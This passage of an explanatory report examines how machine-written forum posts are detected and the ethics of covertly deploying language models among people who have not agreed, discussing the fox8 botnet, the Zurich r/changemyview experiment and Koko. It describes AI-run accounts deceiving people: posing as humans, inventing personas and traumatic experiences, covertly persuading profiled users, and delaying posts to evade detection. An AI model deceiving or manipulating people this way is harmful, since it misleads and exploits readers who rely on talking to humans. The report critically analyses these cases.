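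In a test on 600 human-written and 600 machine-generated answers, SOGPTSpotter classified 97.7 percent correctly, and the commercial detector GPTZero 80.3 percent. The published figures imply that SOGPTSpotter missed 20 of the generated answers and produced 8 false positives, which are human-written answers wrongly flagged as machine-generated.

Classifiers often do worse on subjects and models that were not in their training data. When Ma and colleagues tested their classifier on a question-and-answer site about bitcoin, its F1 score fell from 97.6 to 92.5. F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 91.2 for answers by Claude 3 on Stack Overflow. These scores are still good, but the tested models date from 2024, and people now use much newer ones.

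### Checking for a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker adds while the model generates text. In one simple design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count how many words in a text come from the favoured halves. In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words should come from them, and 130 or more would do so by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. But in a 20-word comment, the same proportion, 13 words or more, would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time.

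Anthropic began watermarking the text of its new Claude models in August 2026 because of European rules, and it applies the mark worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It is also adding the mark to older models, though some may not carry it reliably under every setting. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not present the mark as definitive proof that Claude wrote a text, and that the company warns that a person who quotes Claude may reproduce the mark. According to Axios, a press release written by a person could also carry the mark if Claude tidied or translated it.

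A forum moderator who found this watermark would therefore have good evidence that Claude had produced some of the wording. The account might still belong to a person who writes poor English and used Claude to express their own ideas. A missing watermark proves even less, since the text could come from a model whose maker adds none.

### Why forum posts are harder

Each word gives a detector only a little evidence, so longer texts are easier to classify. Suppose that a machine-written word scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average than a human-written one (an invented figure), and that the words are independent. The average difference in total score then grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Given one text of each kind, the detector would correctly pick the machine-written one 64 percent of the time at 25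 words each, 76 percent at 100 and 92 percent at 400.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, measured the same kind of success rate on Reddit material. They had four language models write posts for real titles and replies to real posts. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished generated posts from human ones 88 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model. For replies, its success rate was 79 percent with GPT-4o but only 55 to 66 percent with the other three models, where guessing would give 50 percent. A second detector, Binoculars, did better on replies, with 94 percent for GPT-4o and 70 percent for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026.

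Even these figures leave out the hardest cases, because Ibrahim and Zaki excluded texts of under 200 characters as too short to score reliably. This removed more than half of the comments in advice communities and nearly three-quarters of those in hobby communities.

It is also unclear whether edited and translated posts should count as machine-generated, such as a post that someone writes in Spanish and a model translates into English. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, observe that researchers have no consistent definition of machine-generated text, and that many detectors learn mainly from model responses to simple, direct prompts. Rewriting also lowers detection rates. In tests by Ma and colleagues, automated rewriting lowered SOGPTSpotter's F1 score by two or three points and GPTZero's by up to six. The tests did not include answers that were partly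 human and partly generated, which may be common on forums.

### When most posts are human

A detector that is rarely wrong about human posts can still be wrong about many of the posts it flags. How many depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are machine-written. If 200 of 10,000 posts (2 percent) are machine-written, a detector that catches 90 percent of them flags 180. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,800 human posts, that adds 98. About 35 percent of the 278 flagged posts were then written by humans.

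| Machine-written share of 10,000 posts | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Innocent share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 69% |

The same detector would have done even worse on the Zurich experiment, where the team posted only 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 comments a day on r/changemyview. Each day it would have caught about 11 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 human comments, so six out of seven flags would have been wrong. Any other bots on the forum would have raised the share of correct flags.

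Ma and colleagues tested their detector on 50,000 randomly chosen Stack Overflow answers from the 17 months after ChatGPT's release. It flagged 146. The researchers proposed edits to 50 of these, replacing each answer with a notice that it was AI-generated and might be misleading. Reviewers on the site accepted 47 of the edits. Two of the three answers whose edits were rejected were very short, and the third was mostly code.

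The 94 percent acceptance rate is encouraging, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The notice gave reviewers a conclusion to agree with, and the researchers did not test whether reviewers would object to the same notice on answers known to be human. The total of 146 is also surprisingly low. In the laboratory test, the detector wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of human answers, a rate that would produce more than 600 false positives in 50,000 human answers. Its false positive rate on the real site must have been below 0.3 percent. That is good for people who write their own answers, but a detector that behaves so differently outside the laboratory may also have missed many machine-written ones.

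The best commercial detectors may now make far fewer mistakes. A 2025 University of Chicago study, cited by Columbia Journalism Review, found that the detector Pangram made "essentially zero" errors of either kind on medium-length to long passages, but that result does not cover short comments. The company claims a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. At that rate, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about one human post instead of 98, and the base rate would hardly matter.

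A comparison of two Pangram AI-text detection models gives reason to be cautious about any single verdict. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's open model to study web pages. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably false positives. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's more accurate commercial model. The two models agreed on 96 percent of these pages, mostly on pages that neither flagged. Pew's statistic for agreement beyond chance, 0.61, implies that two unrelated tools with the same flagging rates would have agreed on about 90 percent. If both models flagged similar shares of pages, roughly half of the flagged pages were flagged by only one model.

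### Who gets wrongly flagged

False positives are more common for some groups than for others. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general communities where people tell similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5 percent of the others. Because the posts from the autism communities were shorter on average, Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7 and 1.2 percent, a difference of five posts per thousand.

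Chambers and Kelley could not confirm which posters were autistic, or that people had written all the flagged posts. But in the second test the detector flagged posts from before 2020 slightly more often than later ones, so recent machine-written posts probably do not explain the gap. Greater predictability does not explain it either, because posts from the autism communities were about as predictable as the others.

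The detector also dates from 2019, when OpenAI released it to recognise GPT-2, so the result may not apply to current products. Some websites may still use it, though. Chambers and Kelley tried another free detector and got exactly the same scores.

Chambers and Kelley also describe earlier research in which several detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native writers. The company Turnitin replied that its own detector did this only for texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that, so the reply is less reassuring for a forum than it may be for a university.

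People who post often are especially likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts at random, someone who writes 50 posts has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. If the person's style causes the errors, they are not random, and checking more posts may only produce more false flags. Chambers and Kelley warn that false accusations can be particularly painful for autistic people, many of whom are very sensitive to rejection.

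### What account records add

Records of an account's activity can help because they do not depend on how its posts are written. Posting speed exposed thegentlemetre, for example, but the Zurich team built in a delay to avoid detection this way, and a person who copies answers from a chatbot will post at a human pace. A new account may look suspicious, but honest members also start with new accounts, and an operator may use old ones.

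Links between accounts are harder to dismiss. If hundreds of accounts follow each other, promote the same websites and make each type of post in the same proportions, they are probably under common control, even if each one seems natural. This evidence does not show that a language model wrote the posts, since people ran networks of automated accounts long before such models existed. It works best against large operations, because a single undisclosed participant has no such network to find.

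### The fox8 botnet

A botnet is a group of automated accounts under common control. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one on Twitter because some of its accounts had tweeted ChatGPT's refusals, apparently because nobody checked the output. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, often using the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for this phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets containing it, from 9,112 accounts.

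The phrase alone proved little, because 76 of the 100 accounts that the researchers checked by hand probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But many of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets and had names suggesting they covered cryptocurrency or economics. One used the name Fox8 News, though it had no connection to the real outlet, and the researchers named the botnet after it.

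All three websites were registered within two days in February 2023. They shared an IP address, took their articles from publishers such as Vox and Forbes, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the accounts that had posted the phrase, 1,140 linked to at least one of the sites, and Yang and Menczer treated these as the botnet.

Most of the accounts looked ordinary on their own. They were typically more than seven years old, with an average of 74 followers and profile descriptions that were often about cryptocurrency. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Only about 3 percent of their tweets linked to the three websites, and they often replied to people or shared other accounts' tweets.

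The pattern was much clearer when the researchers looked at the accounts together. Each followed about 13 others in the group on average, and this number varied much less than it does among real users. Members were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as accounts in a comparison group were. That group was the other accounts that had posted the phrase, so they too had shown some interest in AI.

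The refusals revealed some of the operator's instructions. In 81 percent of 1,205 such tweets, ChatGPT refused to write harmful or abusive content. In another 12 percent, it could not do something, such as browse Twitter. The operator asked for abusive content less often than these figures suggest, because a harmless request rarely produces a refusal.

Detection software did badly. Botometer, a program that rates Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, classified nearly all the bots as human. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's detector of the time did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account's tweets. The average score was 57.7 out of 100 for the bots and 48.6 for a set of known human accounts. The best cut-off between the two groups gave an F1 score of 84.

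The researchers then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets, and it labelled 815 of them, or 41 percent, as bots. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, but only a few seemed suspicious, and they couldn't definitely connect any of those to a language model. Many of the 250 had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave even "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60. The cut-off had looked good on a set that was half bots, but it was useless on ordinary accounts, where bots were probably rare.

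Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", since other operators may be more careful. That is plausible, but their search cannot show how many more such bots exist, because it found only accounts that had posted a refusal and gives no information about how often bots do so. If every such bot had posted one, the total would be the 1,140 accounts they found. If only one in a hundred had, the total would be 114,000. The count also omits any fox8 accounts that never posted a refusal.

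A second search that did not rely on refusals could have helped estimate how often fox8 accounts posted them by mistake. If Twitter had identified the accounts from its own sign-up records, it could have calculated the share that had also posted a refusal. Outsiders do not have those records, and Twitter had ended researchers' free access to its data by the time Yang and Menczer published.

### How much of Reddit is machine-written?

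Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring large samples of ordinary posts, but their estimates depend on the detector's accuracy. The classifier in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, when almost none could have been machine-written. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports the earlier paper's estimate for January 2022 to July 2024 as about 2.5 percent. If the classifier kept flagging human posts at the same rate, people wrote about half of the posts it flagged in that period.

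La Cava and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million out of 38 million, and used a strict threshold for flagging comments as machine-generated. The share flagged was low overall but reached 6.3 percent in r/askscience and 8.5 percent in r/teenagers in single months. Discussion communities, the category that includes r/changemyview, had the lowest rates, with a peak of 1.3 percent in r/politics. A slightly looser threshold doubled the overall estimate.

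The peak in r/teenagers may not be real. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they suspect older text generators wrote them. But teenagers also write that way, and a detector that flags predictable text could easily mistake their comments for generated ones.

On average, no more than about 2 percent of users posted any flagged comments in a given month, and only around a fifth of those users' comments were flagged. Many of these users may use a language model for some comments and write the rest themselves, in which case labeling a whole account as human or machine would be misleading. But the strict threshold could also have missed many of their machine-written comments.

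Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores in 2021–22 and 2024–25 rather than labelling individual posts, and checked whether scores had changed more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Any detector bias against some writers cancels out if it stays the same over time. They estimate that the machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 6 points. The method cannot measure the total share, because an equal increase in both groups would also cancel out. Comments showed no such rise, but the detectors could barely recognise comments by some of the models.

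The newest figures come from Pangram's browser extension, which scanned more than a million posts on five platforms between April and June 2026. The Decoder reports that the extension classified 3 percent of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13 percent of longer ones. It classified 98 percent of replies as human-written. 404 Media explains that the extension checks what its users see as they browse. Popular posts are therefore probably overrepresented. People who install an AI detector may also browse differently from other Reddit users.

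For comparison, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing or editing on 10 percent of English-language web pages in July 2026, and on 35 percent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Reddit's replies seem to have remained much more human than recent web pages.

If Pangram's figures are roughly right, a flag on a long Reddit post is more likely to be correct than one on a reply, because about 13 percent of long posts are AI-written, compared with 2 percent of replies. At those rates, about 7 percent of the long posts flagged by the detector in the earlier example would be human-written, compared with 35 percent of the flagged replies. The real difference is probably larger, because detectors also make fewer mistakes on long texts.

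## Is it wrong to put a language model among people who have not agreed?

Putting a language model among people who have not agreed to it is usually wrong if they rely on the account belonging to a person and nobody tells them otherwise. How wrong it is depends on how much the mistake harms them. Neither members nor software can reliably recognise a short machine-written comment, so members can do little to protect themselves. Whether they find out depends mostly on the person responsible for the account.

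Someone who puts a language model among people who have not agreed to it may be doing one of three things, and each carries different duties. A researcher who posts machine-written comments to study how members react is using people as subjects, and owes them a chance to refuse, protection from harm and an explanation afterwards. A member who pastes in a model's text and presents it as their own owes readers honesty about anything they have to take on trust, such as a claim to have lived through something. An operator who connects a model to an account and lets it post on its own owes readers the same honesty, and must also supervise the account and answer for what it posts.

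### What researchers normally have to ask

The Common Rule, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), is the main set of American rules on research with people. It covers research that US federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so it would not have bound a developer in Buenos Aires writing for his own website or, as far as is known, the Zurich team. But its rules are specific, which makes them a useful test of any plan.

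Under these rules, a person becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains and uses information about them by interacting with them or by changing their surroundings for research purposes. Interaction includes communication, so someone who posts a machine-written reply on a public forum and records the response is doing research on a human subject, even though anyone can read the exchange. Researchers who only watch public behaviour are often exempt.

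Subjects normally have to give informed consent. Before the study starts, the researcher must tell them that it is research and explain its purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks. They must also know that they can refuse or leave without penalty. This is a problem for a study of undisclosed language models, because people who know all this will be looking out for the models.

The rules offer two ways around the problem. One is an exemption for brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance to take part. It allows deception only if they also agree in advance to be misled about, or kept unaware of, the study's nature or purpose. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation from a committee that advises the US health department, explains that review adds little protection to these studies because the risk is low and the prior agreement respects people's autonomy.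 Researchers who don't get that agreement can't use this exemption.

A review board may also waive the consent requirement if it finds that a study meets five conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be impracticable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable private information, it must also be impracticable without that information. The waiver must not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and researchers must give subjects relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate.

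The five conditions for waiving consent do not include the importance of the research. A board weighs importance against risk under a separate requirement, so an important study still needs either consent or a waiver. The Zurich team's main excuse to the moderators was that its topic was too important to leave unstudied.

A study's importance matters more under American psychologists' code of conduct, which permits deception if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. The code forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The Ethics Code Task Force (2025) was revising the code in August 2025, after receiving more than 2,650 comments on a draft, so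 the wording may have changed since.

### Would the Bitcointalk experiment have qualified?

The experiment in Araoz's article never took place, but suppose someone had proposed it to a review board. GPT-3 would write about fifteen posts in a month, and forum members would assume a person had written them.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people meet in daily life. Posts about technology would mostly meet that standard. But some members of a bitcoin forum act on technical advice, and someone who sends coins to the wrong address usually can't get them back. The narrator admits that GPT-3's replies were often irrelevant and does not mention checking them for errors, which a review board would probably have required.

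The narrator could argue that he needed a waiver because members would treat a labelled account differently. That is a good reason not to label each post, but he could still have approached the forum's staff or asked for volunteers. The condition about private information would hardly matter, since members expect strangers to read their posts, although screenshots with user names might embarrass people.

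The narrator chose the forum partly because he disliked many of its members, which counts against him on rights and welfare. The Common Rule separately requires researchers to select subjects fairly, and dislike is a poor reason for selecting them. He also gives the members no information afterwards, though he could have posted an explanation in each thread instead of writing about them on his blog.

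A board might well have approved a better version, in which somebody checked the posts, the forum's staff agreed, and members learned the truth at the end of the month.

### The Zurich study under the same conditions

The University of Zurich considered its researchers' experiment on r/changemyview to be of minimal risk, even after the complaint. According to Retraction Watch, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and pointed to the users' reactions as evidence of harm.

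One of the site's readers suggested that an ethics board might have reached the university's view by reasoning that, if automated manipulation was already common on the forum, the study made things only slightly worse. This fits the comparison with daily life in the American definition, but it has the ugly consequence that researchers may do more to a community that already suffers more manipulation. The study also went well beyond everyday dishonesty, since few people who ask for a debate expect to argue with an invented rape survivor, let alone one whose operators have profiled them.

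The researchers said that telling people about the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". That is plausible if it meant labelling every comment. But the researchers could have asked the moderators, who could have kept the study secret. The moderators later said they would have refused, and in one sense a refusal does make a study impracticable. But if that were enough for a waiver, researchers could go ahead without permission in exactly the cases where people objected.

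The condition on private information is less clear. The profiles came from public posts, so a board might decide that it did not apply. But the profiles also contained guesses about things the person may never have stated, such as ethnicity. The team needed profiles to find out whether personalised arguments work better, but not to find out whether language models can persuade people.

The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) has a stricter local rule that is helpful on members' rights. It forbids researchers to deceive subjects about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Willingness is different from behaviour, since someone might gladly join a study of hidden bots and still react differently to a labelled one. r/changemyview already had a rule against AI-generated comments, which is good evidence that many members would have minded.

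Members learned of the experiment from the moderators, months after the first comments. Someone who awarded a delta in December and then left Reddit may still not know. The psychologists' code would have required an earlier explanation and a chance for each person to withdraw their data. The researchers stopped using the data only after a public outcry.

### The case for secrecy

Defenders of covert studies are right that people behave differently when they know a machine is involved, as they did in the Reddit award experiment by Oda and colleagues, so a study that labels all its accounts can't measure the effect of unlabelled ones.

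They are also right that hostile actors will not ask for permission. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) quotes researchers who describe the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. If such campaigns are already under way, people need to know how well they work. One Retraction Watch reader commented that if members of r/changemyview trusted that everyone there was human, their trust was already misplaced.

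A researcher who copies a hostile actor's methods also does some of the same damage. The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust. Another reader wrote that if such comments became common, they would no longer be persuaded by anything posted online.

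A more interesting defence, from a 2015 post on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, is that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested practice on everyone. People notice the risks and the unequal power in the experiment but overlook them in the practice, a mistake the post calls the A/B illusion. This defence is persuasive when a company is about to change something for all its users anyway and tries two versions first. It doesn't apply to the Zurich team, which had no authority over the forum and could have left it alone.

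These arguments often address different questions. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* analysed the dispute over a Facebook study that had altered the emotional content of people's news feeds without asking them. It found that defenders weighed harms against benefits, while critics questioned who had made one side scientists and the other side subjects. The Zurich dispute followed the same pattern. The university stressed the importance of the results, while a moderator said the researchers had crossed "a line we cannot accept being crossed". Better results would strengthen the university's case without answering the moderator's objection.

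The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of researchers who study technology's effects on society, sided with the critics in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It called the experiment unethical and said the researchers had failed several groups, including people the comments may have manipulated and the marginalised groups the accounts impersonated. The Coalition also worries that companies use such scandals as an excuse to keep honest researchers away from their data. It believes industry is running many more unethical experiments of this kind, with even less oversight, but gives no evidence of how many.

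### Ways to study the question openly

The moderators of r/changemyview contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's study, which used a downloaded copy of their forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". Nobody in OpenAI's study had to argue with a machine they took for a person. OpenAI had a deal with Reddit, but the members had not agreed to this use of their posts either. Still, reusing someone's public post is a much smaller imposition than lying to them. The method's weakness is that the original posters never see the model's comments, so other people have to judge whether the comments are persuasive, and those people may not hold the opinions being disputed.

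Researchers can study something closer to real persuasion by recruiting people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked with either a person or an AI, without learning which. The researchers didn't ask them to guess, because most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to a study but weren't told that its chatbots had an incentive to steer them. The researchers avoided extreme topics such as self-harm. At the end of the session, they revealed the incentive and the study's real purpose, and took questions.

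A recruited study can last for months. Velez and colleagues gave people four weeks to get used to their assistant before eight weeks of hidden persuasion began. Because the team could survey the same people repeatedly, it could measure how far attitudes moved and whether the changes lasted, which the Zurich team could not have learned from deltas. In a side experiment, participants were paid to discuss social media with the assistant, which took a favorable view of it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

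Studying only people who have agreed to take part makes the setting somewhat artificial. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and people who volunteer for a study may be more trusting, or more alert, than those who join a forum on their own. One reader of Retraction Watch suggested that the Zurich team could have started its own section of Reddit with permissive rules, but suspected that too few people would have come. The reader thought this showed how much the researchers were exploiting the work of those who had built a thriving community.

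Researchers could use an existing forum if its members were warned first. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes telling volunteers that a study may involve deception and leaving the details for the debriefing. A forum could post a notice that approved researchers may test undisclosed machine-written comments there over the coming year. Members who disliked this could opt out or leave. A warned community would be more suspicious and might accuse more human members of being bots, so the results would not apply exactly to forums without a notice.

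Athabasca University also describes a test in which researchers explain the whole study, including the deception, to people like the intended subjects and ask whether they would take part. If more than perhaps 5 percent refuse, going ahead is a bad idea. A study that barely passes can still override many people's wishes. If each of the Zurich team's 1,061 posts had come from a different person, 5 percent would have been about 53 unwilling subjects.

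### Can moderators consent for members?

Moderators can let a researcher into their forum, but they can't give informed consent for its members. Under the Common Rule, one person can consent for another only if the law authorises it or, where no law addresses the matter, if the institution's policy recognises that person as able to consent for the subject outside research. Volunteer moderators have no such authority. Members rarely elect them, and someone who posts once may not know they exist.

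Moderators' permission still matters, because some of the harm falls on the community. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that a system built around individual consent may overlook this, and that future guidelines may need to include consulting communities. A forum is worse off if everyone starts to wonder who is real, even if a single poster might not mind having argued with a machine. Moderators are well placed to judge that harm. They can also keep researchers away from certain threads, such as those about sexual violence, and make sure the debriefing reaches people.

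The moderators of r/changemyview were open to research. They had a list of studies the forum had taken part in, and one told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help, especially when researchers "approach us beforehand". The resources the Coalition recommends include the research policy of the Reddit history forum r/AskHistorians and the ethical guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers. Those guidelines favour judging each case in context over applying a fixed checklist, which gives researchers a reason to find out what a particular community expects.

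Members could also take part in the decision. A reader of Retraction Watch borrowed an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, who held that when particular plans must stay secret, you can still ask people whether they accept that type of secret. Researchers could have asked the members of r/changemyview whether they would ever allow deceptive posts for research. The reader expected most of them to say no. A yes from a few hundred voters would not amount to consent from 3.8 million members, but together with the moderators' permission, a notice and a prompt debriefing, it would be far better than what happened.

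### Posting a model's words as your own

People who paste a model's answer into a discussion usually aren't doing research, so they don't need an ethics board's approval. Some also think they have nothing to disclose. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a comment on a Hacker News rule, argues that readers should judge a comment by its content, and that dismissing a good argument because AI helped write it is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The commenter finds it arbitrary to draw the line at AI when people already use spell-checkers and ask friends to proofread.

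This argument is convincing for anything readers can check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a programmer can test a piece of code by running it. But much forum talk is testimony. When someone asks what it is like to be a surrogate mother and an account replies that she was one, the reply is useful only if it describes a real woman's experience. The reply's origin is part of the evidence, so asking about it is not a fallacy. A Retraction Watch reader raised this point about the Zurich personas, wondering whether a generated "single Black parent" reflected real parents or a remix of stereotypes. People can invent experiences too, which is wrong for the same reason, but a model makes it much easier.

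Sincerity also matters. An apology or a message of sympathy means something because somebody meant it, and the wording often matters least. Rob Morris, whose mental health service experimented with GPT-3, compared an e-card with a card that someone went out to buy and post. In the thread reproduced in Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, he wrote that a reply generated in three seconds "feels cheap somehow", however elegant it is.

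Readers also put effort into their answers. If ten members each spend six minutes replying to a post that took a few seconds to generate, together they have spent an hour on it. They may not regret this if the poster reads the replies and learns from them, but they have more reason to feel cheated if the poster pastes the replies straight back into the model.

A person who posts generated text should at least have checked it, be ready to defend it, and not claim experiences they never had. Whether they must also say that they used a model depends on what readers are relying on. Leaving this out may mislead nobody in a thread of technical fixes, but it almost certainly misleads readers in a thread about grief.

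People who write in a second language have a strong case for using a model. If a Brazilian engineer drafts an answer in Portuguese and asks a model for an English version, the idea, the experience and the wish to help are still the engineer's. *Opposing the Ban* argues that such help lets readers judge ideas on their substance. A ban on all AI editing would mostly hurt people like this engineer, whom detectors may already be more likely to flag.

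The argument doesn't cover someone who pastes in a stranger's question and asks the model for an answer, though *Opposing the Ban* treats both this and translation as "assistance". The model has then supplied the thought as well as the English. In translation, a model can still make a tentative claim sound certain, and a writer with weak English may not notice. A short note such as "translated with AI" would let readers allow for that. Some may unfairly take the writer less seriously because of the note, so a forum that wants such notes should make clear that translation is welcome.

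### Koko's messages

Morris co-founded Koko, a nonprofit where people describe their troubles and other users write back. In October 2022, Koko let these helpers ask GPT-3 for a draft, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received support this way, in some 30,000 messages.

Morris announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Recipients had rated messages written with GPT-3 significantly higher than those written by people alone, and response times had halved. But Koko had quickly withdrawn the feature. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", he wrote, explaining that simulated empathy felt empty.

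Many readers concluded that Koko had told vulnerable people about the AI only afterwards. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that recipients did not appear to have been warned in advance. But Morris then told Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that each message had carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that Koko had introduced users to the idea when they joined. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include the label. Morris explained in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team.

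That last explanation is odd, because the team had built the feature and already knew who co-wrote the messages. Morris's remarks to Vice make more sense of it. He said that over time he began to recognise which messages the helpers had barely edited, and that this changed how those messages felt to him. If so, the tweet reported one man's impression in a very misleading way.

The claim that messages were labeled is easier to believe. Morris wrote again in Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) that recipients saw that Koko Bot had helped "every time". But the news reports all rely on him for this, and none describes an independent check. He also called the feature opt-in, which may mean only that helpers could choose whether to use it. Recipients could choose whether to open a message, but that is not the same as agreeing beforehand to take part in a test.

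If the label was there all along, people gave high ratings to messages that openly mentioned a bot, which is nearly the opposite of what the famous tweet suggests. It is not known how many of them noticed or understood the label. Koko was promising on Discord to connect them with "real people who truly get you", so they had some reason to think of the bot as a minor helper.

Morris also argued that a university could have run the same test under an exemption from the consent rules, since it involved no deception, no added risk and no identifying information. But the exemption for harmless experiments covers only adults who agree in advance. New Scientist reported that most of the people who had used Koko's services were adolescents, though this may not have been true of the 4,000 in the test. Morris also said that Koko had no plans to publish a study. But the Common Rule's criterion is whether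 a project aims to produce general knowledge, and he had presented his findings to the public as a lesson about AI and empathy.

As a private organisation, Koko neither needed nor received a review board's approval. But the psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who tries new technology on people seeking mental health support should "overly disclose" what they are doing. After the criticism, Morris wrote that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss when to seek approval in future. Koko would have settled most of the dispute by clearly asking people, before the first message, whether they were willing to receive replies drafted partly by AI.

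### Automated accounts

Koko's helpers at least read what they sent. When a model runs an account by itself, a member may tell it their troubles and no human will ever see the message. That is why the operator of thegentlemetre behaved worse than someone who pastes in an occasional answer. Apparently nobody was there to stop the account from posting an invented history of suicidal thoughts, or to notice if the person who had asked for advice was in danger.

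Labelling a model as an AI solves only part of this. In October 2026, a message titled *Introduction*, signed Velvet Vale (2026), reached the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. According to the message, its sender was an AI participant under human oversight, the list's owner already knew this, and it would stop contributing if it was unwelcome. Ten minutes later, Julian Hopkins, a learning technologist at the University of Glasgow, objected that the person who had created the agent should be introducing it and explaining its purpose, so that members could make an informed choice. The message disclosed that its sender was an AI but did not name a human operator. It also said the agent had already been reading the list for several weeks, which members had been given no say in.

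Hopkins's objection is sound. Members can't hold a model responsible for bad advice, and they need to know whom to contact if an account causes problems. An operator who stays anonymous to the public, perhaps for good reasons, could still give the moderators a name.

### Araoz's own readers

Araoz deceived the readers of his website, not Bitcointalk's members. His confession on the same page was an unusually quick debriefing, since anyone who kept reading reached it within minutes. He collected no data about these readers, and they lost little but time.

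He could not have warned readers at the top of the article without spoiling the demonstration. But the article also portrayed members of a real forum as easily fooled, without their consent. Only readers who reach the confession learn that the experiment never took place.

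## What do platforms and laws now require?

Some forums ban machine-written contributions, others label them, and the law requires less than most forums do. Hacker News and Stack Overflow ban them. LessWrong requires authors to mark text that a model wrote, while the EA Forum uses software to mark it. Reddit labels automated accounts but lets people post a model's text as their own unless a community forbids it. California's bot law covers only deception meant to sell something or sway an election. The EU's rules are broader, but they probably exempt many research projects and don't cover most people who paste in a model's answer by hand.

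### Hacker News writes its ban down

In August 2020, the moderator dang said that Hacker News's ban on bots covered GPT-3's comments. He expected undisclosed generated comments to do some good by making readers look at comments more closely and expect more of them, but also some harm by leading readers to accuse each other of posting generated text. He wanted the novelty to wear off before doing anything else.

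The ban did not appear in the site's written guidelines. In 2025 dang was still reluctant to add it, partly because it arguably followed from the existing rules and partly because the area was changing fast. He also thought members were handling the problem well. He added that the guidelines were never a complete list of what the site forbids. Keeping the ban unwritten left moderators free to adapt, but a newcomer could break it without knowing it existed.

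By March 2026, Hacker News had changed its policy, and its guidelines now prohibit generated or AI-edited comments. A thread about the change, usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, received 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

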